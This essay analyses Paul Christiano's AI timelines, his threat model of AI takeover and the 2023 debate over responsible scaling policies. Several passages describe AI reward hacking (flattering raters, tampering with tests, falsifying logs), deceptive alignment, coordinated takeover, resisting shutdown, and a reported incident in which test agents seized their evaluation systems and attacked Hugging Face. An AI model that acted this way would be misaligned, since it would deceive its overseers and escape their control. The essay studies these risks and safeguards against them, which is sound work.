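Christiano replied that all these numbers were "pretty made up", and that the 40% probably dated from before ChatGPT, or before he had seen GPT-4. (Six or nine months before the interview would have been after ChatGPT came out, so he was not sure when he had made the forecast either.) Patel moved on and asked how large a model would have to be, but Christiano first went back to the earlier question. He said his 50% and 25% would suggest something like 60% by 2040 instead of 40%, and that he had no idea which of the two he would endorse on reflection.

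The gap between the 40% and 60% forecasts is wider than it looks. If nobody has built a Dyson sphere by 2030, the 40% forecast implies a 29% chance of one during the 2030s, or about 3.4% a year. The 60% forecast implies a 53% chance, or about 7% a year, which is about twice as high. Christiano thought companies would scale up much faster in the next four or five years than afterwards, which gave him one reason to expect a low rate in the 2030s, but he did not use it to defend the 40% forecast.

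### Forty per cent or sixty

Towards the end, Patel asked how Christiano's timelines had changed since he began thinking about AI in about 2010. Christiano answered from memory, and the percentages in the first two rows below follow from the yearly rates he recalled. He was talking about "crazy" AI in general, so the rows do not describe exactly the same event.

| Date of forecast | What he recalled expecting | By 2030 | By 2040 |
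|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Nothing drastic for ten years, then about 1% a year | about 9% | about 17% |
| 2016 | Nothing drastic for five years, then 1–2% a year | 9–17% | 17–32% |
| 2019 | | about 10% | 25–30% |
| 2023, as first stated | | 15% | 40% |
| 2023, after Patel's questions | | | about 60% |

The estimates in the 2030 column change little because each year without powerful AI made that date less likely, which roughly cancelled out the effect of good progress. The 2040 estimates keep rising. Christiano suspected his 40% was "too sticky" and should be higher.

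This is a weakness. Someone who expects to raise an estimate when he reviews it should raise it straight away. Until he does, he is quoting a number he doesn't quite believe, and other people will repeat it on his authority.

It was also unusually honest. Patel had dropped the subject, and Christiano could have done the same. He had never put a number on his allowance for delays, so he could have defended the 40% by making the allowance as large as he needed. Instead he worked out in public that his assumptions contradicted his forecast. His claims became more alarming under Patel's questioning, whereas Leahy's had become milder when Greenberg questioned him in June.

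Christiano was honest in the exchange, but his estimate was weakly supported. How much that matters depends on how a listener uses the number. Anyone deciding whether to take AI seriously would reach the same answer at 40% or 60%. Someone planning a research programme that will take until 2040 has a 60% chance of finishing in time on one figure and a 40% chance on the other. Christiano's broader judgement held up under questioning. He had more sympathy with people who asked how powerful AI could fail to arrive in three years than with people who were sure it would not arrive in eight.

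### From training to takeover

Christiano's account of an AI takeover begins with an economy in which AI already does most of the work. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers in February 2023, he imagined AI systems running factories and data centres, writing most code, handling most financial trades and fighting any wars. He said people already live among things they don't understand, such as an Amazon warehouse. In 2023 some person still understood the warehouse, but in the world he described nobody would, and AI systems would do most of the monitoring of other AI systems.

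He expected this to happen even if things went well. He thought that if every AI in such a world wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed, so people would be relying on the AIs not to want to.

The danger comes from how developers would train these systems. When people can no longer judge an AI's decisions, they can still let it act, measure the results and train it to do whatever scored well. An AI might learn to get high scores by any means available, which researchers call reward hacking. It could flatter the people who rate it. A coding system could write programs that interfere with the tests, falsify the logs, or replace the software engineers use to log in to a server so that they can't see what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems that had disempowered everyone could record whatever scores they liked.

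Christiano did not expect AI to move steadily along that scale, because people would catch the small cheats and penalise them. An AI that had been caught might learn either not to cheat or to cheat only where nobody would notice. Both lessons would eliminate visible cheating, and he did not know which one training would teach.

Training might also produce one of the sleeper agents that Alexander's pessimists feared, a problem researchers call deceptive alignment. Christiano gave Patel the example of a model that wants paperclips but is being trained to collect apples. If it understands its situation, it will collect apples so that training doesn't change its real aim, and return to paperclips later. He wanted researchers to build such a model on purpose and find out whether it behaved this way. He thought they could already get weak examples of reward hacking from GPT-4. He expected dangerous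 deception to come later, though he would not put the chance of it in GPT-5 below one in a thousand.

One rebellious AI would not get far, since the others could report it or stop it. Christiano compared an AI takeover to a coup, in which each soldier obeys for as long as he expects the rest to obey. AI systems that would like more control may all behave well while a takeover looks hopeless, and then all join in once it looks likely to work. A war could make a takeover look more likely to work, because people would find it harder to notice or correct strange behaviour. A few systems misbehaving at once could also convince others that people were losing control.

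Patel asked how much this scenario depended on a race between countries or companies. Christiano thought the race was the most likely reason people would not turn the AI off. AI systems would eventually be able to prevent a shutdown, he said, but competition would stop people from attempting one much sooner. A country with a robot army could not switch it off in the middle of a war. He said competition also explains why people would rely on systems they did not understand in the first place, since each developer can say that its rivals are more reckless.

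Refusing to use AI in weapons would not remove the danger either. An escaped AI would not hold back in the same way, and its advantage would grow the longer people did. Christiano thought it would most likely have human helpers. Some would doubt the danger, some would be victims of fraud or threats, and some might find its terms acceptable.

Patel said this was much more gradual than the usual story of an AI that wakes up and escapes. Christiano agreed that the build-up would be gradual, but thought the failure itself was reasonably likely to be abrupt.

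As in April, Christiano gave roughly even odds that people would survive a takeover. He argued that the AIs would gain little by killing people, because they could take almost everything and destroy humanity's ability to fight while killing relatively few. His second, stranger argument was that an AI about to take over can't be certain that its chance is real, because humans who had succeeded in making AI safe might be running a simulation to see what it would do. If those humans promised a tiny share of the universe to any AI that spared people, and the AI gave up almost nothing by sparing them, the bargain would be worth taking. Patel answered, "Let's hope they fall for that". The argument offers little comfort, because it depends on AIs that reason in this way and humans who would keep the promise.

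In his talk, Christiano called these outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the "tens of percent". Greenberg's objection to Leahy, that a long series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole, applies less to Christiano's account. Christiano said that a critic could remove almost any single part of it and some risk would remain, because most parts make a takeover easier without being essential to it. A takeover does require AIs with a motive to take over, though, and in early 2023 he had little evidence that training would produce such AIs.

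Christiano expected that, if the problem was real, researchers would see fairly convincing examples in the laboratory first. He doubted that the examples would stop anyone. He said people would carry on building language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) lists the evidence he presented. Models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which is the worse of the two lessons he had described in 2023. He also discussed an incident that July in which agents OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According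 to *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (AFP, 2026), the agents acted together on a large scale.

Christiano thought the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Those two missing elements are the most important parts of his account, so the attack is much better evidence for reward hacking and cooperation between AIs than for a desire for control.

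### Whether RLHF made things worse

Christiano had helped to invent RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether that had been worth it. Christiano accepted without much resistance that alignment research is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful purposes. He reasoned that an AI that does what its users want is more useful, so better alignment contributes to every other harm that useful AI can do, whereas people would not build the systems at all if alignment were bad enough.

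Patel worried that a dictatorship could read a published method and use it to train models never to contradict Mao Zedong Thought. Christiano thought the methods would work just as well for that purpose. He pointed out that even a very authoritarian ruler needs many people to carry out his orders, and that obedient AI could remove that need.

Christiano still thought alignment research did more good than harm. He estimated that it would significantly reduce the risk of takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He was less sure about ChatGPT, but guessed that its publicity had been harmful overall because it sped up development. The publicity had also got governments talking about AI. Without it, the shock would have come with GPT-4 or some later model, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

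Patel found this hard to follow, because if slower AI is good for leaving more time for alignment research, it makes no sense to give up that research to slow AI down. Christiano agreed. He said that a critic of alignment research needs another reason to want delay, and that there was a good one, because governments were using the time to prepare.

A delay in 2023 would have gained less time than it seemed to, because researchers would have made the easy improvements faster afterwards. Christiano guessed that this catching up would cancel half to two-thirds of a one-year delay, leaving four to six months. He still thought a pause would be worthwhile, unless companies kept stockpiling chips and building data centres during it.

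Christiano defended his work on RLHF by saying that it was a simple idea somebody would have tried anyway, so he had mostly made it happen sooner. This reduces his blame and his credit equally. He also said that RLHF fixes crude failures, such as a model imitating odd things people write online, but doesn't address most of the problems that make people worry about alignment. By his own account, then, the case for RLHF is weaker than the case for alignment research as a whole. RLHF made AI much easier to sell and gave little protection against a takeover, though he had meant it as one step towards methods that might protect against one.

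### Systems that might want to rebel

Patel also asked whether there was a point at which controlling an intelligent being became wrong. Christiano said his own research was meant to avoid building AI that has its own goals and helps people only because doing so serves those goals. Other researchers start from the assumption that an AI would kill people if it could, and look for ways to use it safely anyway. Christiano was happy to have their methods as a backup in case a developer had misjudged a system, but he did not think anyone should go ahead with a system that needed them.

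Christiano said that if somebody warns that a planned AI might want to overthrow human society, the developer should either conclude that the warning is probably wrong or mostly back off. He compared going ahead anyway to a country worried about an armed uprising proposing to create another trillion people who would want to join it.

He also objected on moral grounds. He saw a significant chance that developers would eventually build AI systems it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and he was too unsure to dismiss the possibility even for GPT-4. He most disliked a future in which companies accepted that their systems were persons and still produced them in vast numbers for profit.

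Christiano also did not want humanity to hand over the world to whichever model came next, which he said would be "some random system shaped by web text and what was good for making money". Patel raised this partly because Christiano was then a trustee of the body that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board. Christiano replied that he would be unhappy if Anthropic, or he, made such a decision for everyone.

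He hedged far less here than he had about dates. But his rule depends on the word "probably" and sets no threshold for how sure a developer has to be. In April he had put the chance of a takeover at 22%. A developer who accepted that estimate could build its systems because they were probably harmless, or could decide that a chance of more than one in five was a good reason to stop.

### What Patel could test and what he took on trust

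Patel introduced Christiano as the leading AI safety researcher and the person whom laboratories and governments ask for advice on their safety plans. He still challenged Christiano's forecasts, which are easier to check than the research because anyone can do so with simple multiplication.

Christiano spent more than half an hour describing his current project, a search for a new kind of explanation for a model's behaviour. The explanation would be a step-by-step argument from the numbers inside the model, like a mathematical proof with looser standards. Suppose a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is in training. The explanation for its good behaviour would then depend on some internal pattern that appears whenever the model detects this. A computer could raise an alarm if the pattern was ever missing, even if the model was still behaving well and nobody knew what the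 pattern meant.

At the end of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel said that Christiano's theoretical alignment work had taken him weeks to understand. He trusted Christiano enough to assume it had merit, but asked how people could detect bullshit when somebody presented a scheme for alignment. Christiano said that most people couldn't with theoretical work like his, and would have to put in a lot of effort or defer to somebody who had. His candid answer left most of the audience with no better reason to believe in the project than Patel's trust in Christiano.

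Christiano did mention one forecast that could already be checked. He had been betting against the chip-maker Nvidia since about 2016 and had "been destroyed on that bet", though he still thought the company was overvalued. One investment is weak evidence about anyone's judgement of AI, but it shows that a well-informed person can reason carefully about a technology for years and still lose money on it.

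### From the AI Safety Institute to OpenAI's board

Christiano was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 to 2026, during which time the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) notes that he served under two administrations, so the complaints about a doomer holding the post did not end his career there. In August 2026 he went back to running the Alignment Research Center and remained a government adviser.

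On 9 September he announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company he left in 2021. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which can approve or block the release of new models, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. This gave him a vote on releases at one of the companies he had been pressing in October 2023 to write their own responsible scaling policies.

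In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that a sudden acceleration in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Critics can reasonably reply that having a respected person on the board reassures people regardless of what he writes.

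### The 2023 timelines in late 2026

Christiano also gave a new forecast in the statement. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of its AI research within 18 months. Christiano was "extremely uncertain" and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

Once AI can do this research, each improvement might help it find the next one faster. Whether that happens depends on how much better the algorithms get when research effort doubles. If they become more than twice as efficient, the same computers can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement is larger than the last. If they become only one and a half times as efficient, the rounds shrink, and in a simple model research effort levels off at about five times its starting level.

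In 2023 Christiano had told Patel that he was about 50-50 on whether the runaway version was possible without a growing supply of chips. He gave a 20% or 30% chance to an extremely fast, software-driven takeoff, and guessed that Carl Shulman, a researcher Patel had also interviewed, would give it about 60%. By September 2026 he sounded much closer to Shulman. He still called the evidence very uncertain, but TuttoTech quotes him as saying that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He expected people to lose control of the resulting systems permanently unless alignment improved, and said that most people might die.

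Christiano returned to Patel's podcast in November 2026. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's position: without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano himself said, a little more loosely, that there was "a reasonable chance" that AI systems much better than humans at almost everything would exist in a year. Apart from the timing, thezvi thought this was remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

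If Christiano still allowed about two years between such systems and a Dyson sphere, a one in three chance by late 2027 would imply considerably more than 15% by the end of 2029. His 40% for 2040 looks even further below what the new estimate would imply. Nobody can score either forecast yet, and building on that scale might take much longer than he assumed. But his beliefs have moved a long way in the direction Patel's arithmetic pointed.

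Progress since 2023 gives him some reason for the change. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen faster since April 2024 than it did before. Evidence about economic value, which Christiano had hoped would narrow his error bars, is harder to interpret. One chapter of the November interview is titled "METR says AI progress doubled, so why is revenue growth slowing?" METR, which began as the evaluation team at Christiano's own research centre, measures how capable AI systems are.

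Other forecasters also expect powerful AI soon, though few are as specific as Christiano about the next twelve months. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that Patel himself now predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In 2023, Patel had used Amodei's views to ask why Christiano's timelines were so long, but by 2026 Christiano was warning about the coming year.

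It is less clear whether his estimate of the danger has changed. In the Hinton Lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That is more than twice the 22% he gave in April 2023, but the earlier estimate included the effect of the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. He hoped the odds would be better than even in practice, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

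## Where the three disagreed, and the autumn 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

The table shows what Tegmark, Christiano and Leahy said in 2023 about the danger and what to do about it, with Yudkowsky's answers for comparison.

| Question | Tegmark | Christiano | Leahy | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is disaster? | No number, but "very confident" of losing control if AGI comes soon as a black box | 22% for AI takeover, 46% for any irreversible damage to humanity's future | No number, but everyone dies if nothing changes | No number, but no good outcome unless he is wrong in a helpful way |
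| How soon? | Cited forecasts of AGI in 2026 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for AI able to build a Dyson sphere | Within a few years | Perhaps three years, perhaps fifteen |
| By what chain of events? | Competing companies build something more capable that does not need people | The economy comes to depend on AI nobody understands, and the systems seize control together | AI agents pursuing ordinary goals gain money and power and push people aside | An AI improves itself, hides its intentions and kills everyone at once |
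| What should people support? | A six-month pause, then a regulator like the FDA | Responsible scaling policies, then regulation | Governments stopping the race | Almost nothing on Bankless, a halt to AI soon afterwards |
| How does he answer doubters? | Says that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable | Works through the objection, sometimes changing his estimate | Offers a vivid comparison, then often softens his claim | Says that the proposed remedy assumes a solution nobody has |

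### Shared beliefs and different manners

Christiano, Leahy and Tegmark all thought that people could build AI far more capable than themselves, and that nobody yet knew how to control it. They thought such AI could be dangerous without hating people. They feared later systems, not the chatbots of 2023.

They also thought the danger was too big for companies to handle alone. Although Christiano promoted a voluntary policy, he wrote in his October 2023 post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action "isn't enough" and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately.

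Some of the apparent disagreements were mostly about tone. In an April 2023 interview with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023), Leahy said RLHF had no chance of solving alignment and compared it to "clicker training an alien". When people give a thumbs-down to a model that has threatened a user, he said, it might learn not to threaten users, not to get caught, or not to use the word "green". He added that Christiano would also say RLHF was no solution, and Christiano told Patel much the same in October, in far milder words. The difference in tone could make it sound as if Leahy was attacking a method Christiano believed in.

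They were also closer than they sounded on how careful developers should be. Leahy wanted to limit training to around the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4, which Hotz thought absurdly low. In a reply to a reader of his October post, Christiano said he would vote for stricter protective measures on any system bigger than LLaMA, which was less capable than GPT-4. He was asking for precautions rather than a ban. He expected to be outvoted, and planned to state his view and then look for a compromise.

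Tegmark's cheerful manner could lead listeners to underestimate how worried he was. He was confident that a hurried AGI project would end in a loss of control, which put him closer to Leahy than to Christiano.

### Takeoff speed and the chance of a warning

Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast takeoff with no smaller disaster first. Christiano expected takeoff to last about a year. Leahy expected it to last a few years at most, and in April he told the Future of Life Institute that it had already begun. Tegmark gave no estimate of his own but cited forecasters who expected superintelligence within a year of AGI.

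Apart from Yudkowsky's, these estimates overlap a good deal. Christiano and Leahy disagreed more about whether people would get a warning they could use. The institute's host asked Leahy when an AI would publish a correct and interesting scientific paper. He replied that by the time an AI could do real science, it would be too late unless somebody had already aligned it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described a test in Anthropic's safety policy of how well a model could work on its own in a laboratory. He thought a model would probably pass it before it could greatly speed up AI research or cause most kinds of catastrophe, so a pass would be an early warning.

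A developer can safely wait for a test result before stopping only if Christiano is right. If the first clear sign of danger is a system that nobody can stop, the developer will learn of the danger too late to act.

Leahy also predicted that the world would end before more than 10% of the cars on the street were autonomous. By late 2026 autonomous cars had not passed that share, so the prediction was still unresolved.

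### How hard alignment is

Tegmark believed people could build a safe kind of AI if they took their time, while Christiano was unsure how hard the problem would be.

Leahy thought developers should treat a system as unsafe until someone had shown it was safe. He argued that a small hole in a wall may not matter much if intruders push at random, but matters a great deal if a clever intruder is looking for it. He told the Future of Life Institute that a real alignment method should make it impossible for anyone on the internet to get a current model to say something its makers had tried to prevent. He compared lesser improvements to protecting a password file by moving it two folders deeper.

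His test is useful because anyone can try it, but it does not measure the danger very well. A model that a user can trick into being rude may have no goal of taking over anything, as Hotz argued in August, and a sleeper agent might pass the test perfectly.

Christiano told Patel he would want two kinds of evidence before anyone widely released a human-level system. The first would come from testing how the system behaves when it has a chance to cause harm, for example when other AIs appear to be starting a rebellion. These tests mean little if the system can tell it is being tested, so he suggested training a model specifically to distinguish the tests from real use and checking that it fails.

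He expected this safeguard to stop working at some level of ability, so he also wanted researchers to try hard to produce deception in the laboratory. If they could not produce it under the most favourable conditions, that would be somewhat reassuring. If they could, which he thought more likely, they would need to understand what caused it and show that their remedies worked with a margin of safety. He said the case for safety would probably require new science. Leahy could have accepted most of this, but he did not expect developers to have the evidence in time, whereas Christiano thought they might gather it as they went along.

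### Leahy on Yudkowsky and Christiano

About 34 minutes into the April interview, the host described Christiano and Yudkowsky as both using mathematics to prove things about alignment. Leahy said the two men "would scream if you put them in the same bucket". He warned that his account of each would be a straw man, because their views were subtle and even people who knew Christiano well described them wrongly.

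As Leahy understood it, Christiano was working on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what an AI really believes even if it is trying to deceive people. Yudkowsky's institute had worked on more basic questions, such as what an agent is and how a system could know that its successors would share its aims. Leahy thought much of the institute's research assumed that neural networks were too hard to align, so people would have to build a different kind of AI.

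Leahy was "pretty sympathetic" to Yudkowsky and said he would probably do similar research if he had fifty years. He did not think he had that long, so he was working on CoEm as a compromise between a fully understood system and a black box. He thought Christiano was too optimistic about many things and that Christiano's current project was too hard, but he admitted that whenever he raised an objection, Christiano had a good answer.

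Leahy remembered Christiano's doom probability as about 30% on the current path, and inferred that Christiano did not think formal proofs were necessary for survival. The inference is reasonable even if the number was slightly off. A week later Christiano published his own estimates of 22% for takeover and 46% for all irreversible damage.

### The risk if nobody makes a special effort

Christiano's 22% already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. A commenter on his breakdown suggested separating the question of how likely disaster would be if attempts to govern AI were non-existent or mostly ineffective from the question of how likely governments and companies were to react well. The commenter put the first probability at 95% or more, because building very powerful AI seemed somewhat easier than aligning it, and was pessimistic about the second, partly because of the world's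 response to Covid-19.

Christiano replied that he would give about a 50% chance of takeover if there were no policy effort to avoid one. Companies might still solve the problem because they wanted a good product or because their staff were modestly concerned. He then clarified that the 50% was for a takeover by systems that humans build, assuming no effort to avoid it. His ordinary estimate for such a takeover, with the efforts he expected, was 15%. On these figures, those efforts would cut the risk by 70%. If people never made an effort, he thought a takeover would eventually be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

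The 50% and 95% estimates have different conditions, so the gap between them isn't simply a disagreement. Christiano gave 50% for a case in which people did nothing, and he left open whether the problem would turn out to be easy. The reader explained that the 95% was for a case in which whatever people did was not enough. That condition excludes most of the cases in which the problem is easy, because modest measures would be enough in those.

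Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies will solve alignment in the normal course of business, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that AI will take over unless people make a great effort. If nobody makes that effort, the chance of takeover is 50%. But if someone learns that the measures people took were insufficient, the problem must have been hard, so the chance is close to 100%. A person could therefore give both answers without changing their beliefs about alignment.

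The different conditions do not explain the whole gap. The reader's original question had included governance that did not exist, which is close to what Christiano was imagining. Christiano also thought the numbers reflected a real disagreement. He had "very little idea" how serious a problem takeover would be, and the arguments that it was the default outcome had not persuaded him. He said someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix could reasonably double his takeover estimates, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

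Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that he expected people to die as "the default outcome of the default world", although different decisions could still prevent it. He did not expect his own CoEm research to succeed in time.

This disagreement affects policy more than the one about takeoff speed. If companies have a fair chance of success without outside pressure, making them somewhat more careful could save many lives in expectation. If they are almost certain to fail, they need to stop, and helping them proceed more carefully may do little good.

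### How far to trust AI companies

Tegmark thought competition had trapped decent executives. In April Leahy said he did not care about their motives, only that they were racing towards AGI without a solution to alignment. By June he was saying that ideology drove them and that they could simply stop. He distrusted them so much that he had become less opposed to military control of AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that armies did terrible things, but that in a democracy they had a chain of command, and a senator who wanted a hearing could usually get one.

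For Yudkowsky, trust hardly mattered. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, a well-meaning company will fail just like a reckless one.

Christiano wanted each company to write down what it would do, so that outsiders could compare the policies and complain about the weak ones instead of having to trust the companies. A supporter who commented on his post argued that a company's motives hardly mattered, and that people should ask whether a particular policy would make good laws easier or harder to pass. The supporter and Leahy both set motives aside, but only the supporter thought a written commitment could change what a company did.

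Some readers thought Leahy gave the companies too little credit. One argued that he relied on their leaders' admissions of danger, and that if Meta and Nvidia had been leading the field, their executives might have dismissed the risk as science fiction. Another replied that well-known researchers would probably have spoken up anyway once models became impressive. Neither could show what would have happened, but the first was right that the companies themselves often supplied Leahy's best evidence against them.

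### How a responsible scaling policy works

These differences became a public argument over responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the main statement of the idea, came out on 26 September 2023, when METR was still part of Christiano's research centre. The team credited Christiano with much of the content and design. Anthropic had adopted such a policy a week earlier.

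The developer specifies which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue with its current protections, how it will test for those abilities, and what better protections it would need. If a model develops one of those abilities before the better protections are ready, the developer stops making more capable models until they are. It also explains how outsiders can check that it is keeping these commitments.

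METR gave the example of a model that could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting this help and have security strong enough to prevent theft of the model. If it could not prevent the misuse, it could not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as well as it could and avoid developing more like it. For an AI that could cause human extinction, the pause in development might last indefinitely.

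The tests need a wide margin for error. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method for Anthropic's policy said that a model would pass a task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time. The testers would spend about $1,000 on computing for each task and give the model practice on similar ones. The low bar makes sense because a user can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Christiano thought there was more than a 90% chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

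METR also planned for a case where careful companies slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. A developer might then continue, but only after exhausting other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The exception is understandable, but it weakens the promise just when companies are in the competition trap that Tegmark had described to Fridman.

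### Christiano's defence

Patel put this problem to Christiano in October, asking whether the policies would just slow down the most responsible companies. Christiano conceded that a company might accept more risk if its rivals were going to be reckless anyway. He still thought it useful for the company to have said what safe development would require. People could then point to a specific precaution that a competitor had not taken, and legislators could use the policy as a model.

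Patel also worried that if a company announced a pause because its model could design weapons, it would be telling China what to steal. Christiano said that security had to be in place before a leak could be catastrophic. He added that a company could publish the level of ability it was prepared to handle, and improve its protections before any model reached that level, without announcing what its models could do.

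In his October post, Christiano wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until developers were better prepared. He thought the current risk was low enough for a company to continue if it had a good plan for noticing danger and responding to it. He also thought a long, global pause that halted production of some computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence.

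He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West, partly because of chip stockpiling, which he also mentioned to Patel, and partly because some work might move to countries with weaker rules. He suggested that governments could instead require better protections before companies trained larger models, or limit how fast the computing power used for training grew.

Christiano's most disputed claim was that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. One reader called this wild and thought that even very good policies would lead to a pause of a few years at most. Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation, including export controls on countries that refused to take part, and that he expected a pause to last much longer if alignment proved extremely difficult. The reader then slightly raised their estimate of how much strong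 regulation would reduce the risk, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. If the starting risk were 20%, Christiano's tenfold cut would leave 2%, while the reader's revised estimate would leave 16%.

By this point Christiano was defending rules that most of the world would enforce, while Anthropic had adopted a voluntary policy that it could rewrite. Even if both contained the same tests, they would not reduce the risk by the same amount. Calling both "responsible scaling policies" made the voluntary version sound much more effective than it was.

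Another reader asked whether the tenfold cut covered the other ways people might ruin the future, such as creating a permanent dictatorship. Christiano replied that the policies would not address them. Those outcomes made up 15 of the 46 percentage points in his April breakdown, so even if a policy cut the other 31 points tenfold, about 18 would remain.

### The objections

Leahy and his allies wanted governments to set the limits. In *Taking control*, a paper published that October, Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, called voluntary commitments inappropriate and insufficient (Miotti, 2023). He proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train an AI, and a multinational consortium to develop AGI under democratic oversight. He also directed a new campaign group, ControlAI, and Leahy was one of the people behind it.

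ControlAI campaigned against the policies before the British government's AI safety summit in November. In its own account, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group said the policies would let companies scale up "without limits or guardrails". This was inaccurate, since METR's version was built around limits. A fairer complaint would have been that the companies would write the limits themselves and could change them.

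Leahy was invited to the summit. In October he told Stacey and Milmo (2023), in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*, that powerful technology companies were trying to "capture" the meeting. He expected governments to agree on regulation that would let companies keep developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked.

ControlAI also hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano giving his 10–20% and 50% estimates. The slogan on the back was "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The group was using his warnings to discredit the policy he had proposed in response to them. Some people saw this as an attack on Christiano and others thought it used him as a respected authority on the danger, though it could easily have been both.

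A more careful objection came from readers worried about dangers nobody had thought of. They argued that a developer could fix every problem it knew about and still miss the one that mattered, so they wanted companies to show that continuing was safe before doing so. Christiano accepted that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but said that people could not shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted and would first have to convince governments and developers. He thought a specific policy gave critics something to attack, unlike a vague promise to be careful.

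Some critics also disliked the name, because "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue and that it can be responsible. Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that even a tenfold cut in risk would leave a lot of it, and that people could reasonably object to calling a private company responsible if it was causing a 1% risk of extinction.

### The argument about honesty

On 24 October, Leahy and his Conjecture colleague Gabriel Alfour turned the policy dispute into a moral one in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, and that companies were using this public support to dismiss anyone who wanted to stop. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying,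 and said the "loudest silence" came from Christiano.

Christiano replied with a link to his post, which he had written the week before because several people had asked for his views. He said he had never hidden them. He often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

His reply answers the charge of lying well, since the post contains almost exactly what Leahy and Alfour said he would not write. Another reader pointed out that someone may want a $20 minimum wage but campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is honest as long as the campaigner does not hide the preference for $20.

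Ryan Greenblatt, who was friendly with many of the people Leahy and Alfour criticized, objected that the two had treated several kinds of pause as one. Stopping large training runs may achieve little if companies keep making chips and improving algorithms. He said a sufficient pause would be more like asking the main chip companies to mostly shut down. A person could oppose a pause on large training runs and support the broader one without hiding their views.

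Leahy and Alfour had a better case about the impression the campaign gave. METR edited its page on 26 October, two days after their essay appeared, because readers worried that the team seemed to be offering the policies as a substitute for regulation. The new version says that voluntary commitments will not be enough. Leahy and Alfour had also complained that the team called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The edited version does not contain that phrase.

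Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano's centre, made a different objection. He said that accusing someone of bad faith without strong evidence makes a discussion almost impossible to continue, because nobody can then take the other person's words at face value. Asking Christiano whether an immediate pause would be safer would have got a clearer answer than accusing him of silence.

### What became of the policies

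At first the policies spread quickly. According to *On the UK Summit*, the biggest AI companies, including Meta, all published safety policies for the November summit. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that none was close to adequate, though some were importantly better than others.

Control AI claims it reversed official support for the policies. It says the prime minister refused to use the term when asked and the summit's communiqué did not endorse the policies. The group had an interest in claiming credit. The British government had also asked companies about "responsible capability scaling", so the idea persisted under a slightly different name.

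Christiano had predicted that voluntary policies would make regulation easier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the latest version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is good evidence against the fear that the policies would prevent any regulation, but it does not show that the laws are strict enough to do what Christiano wanted.

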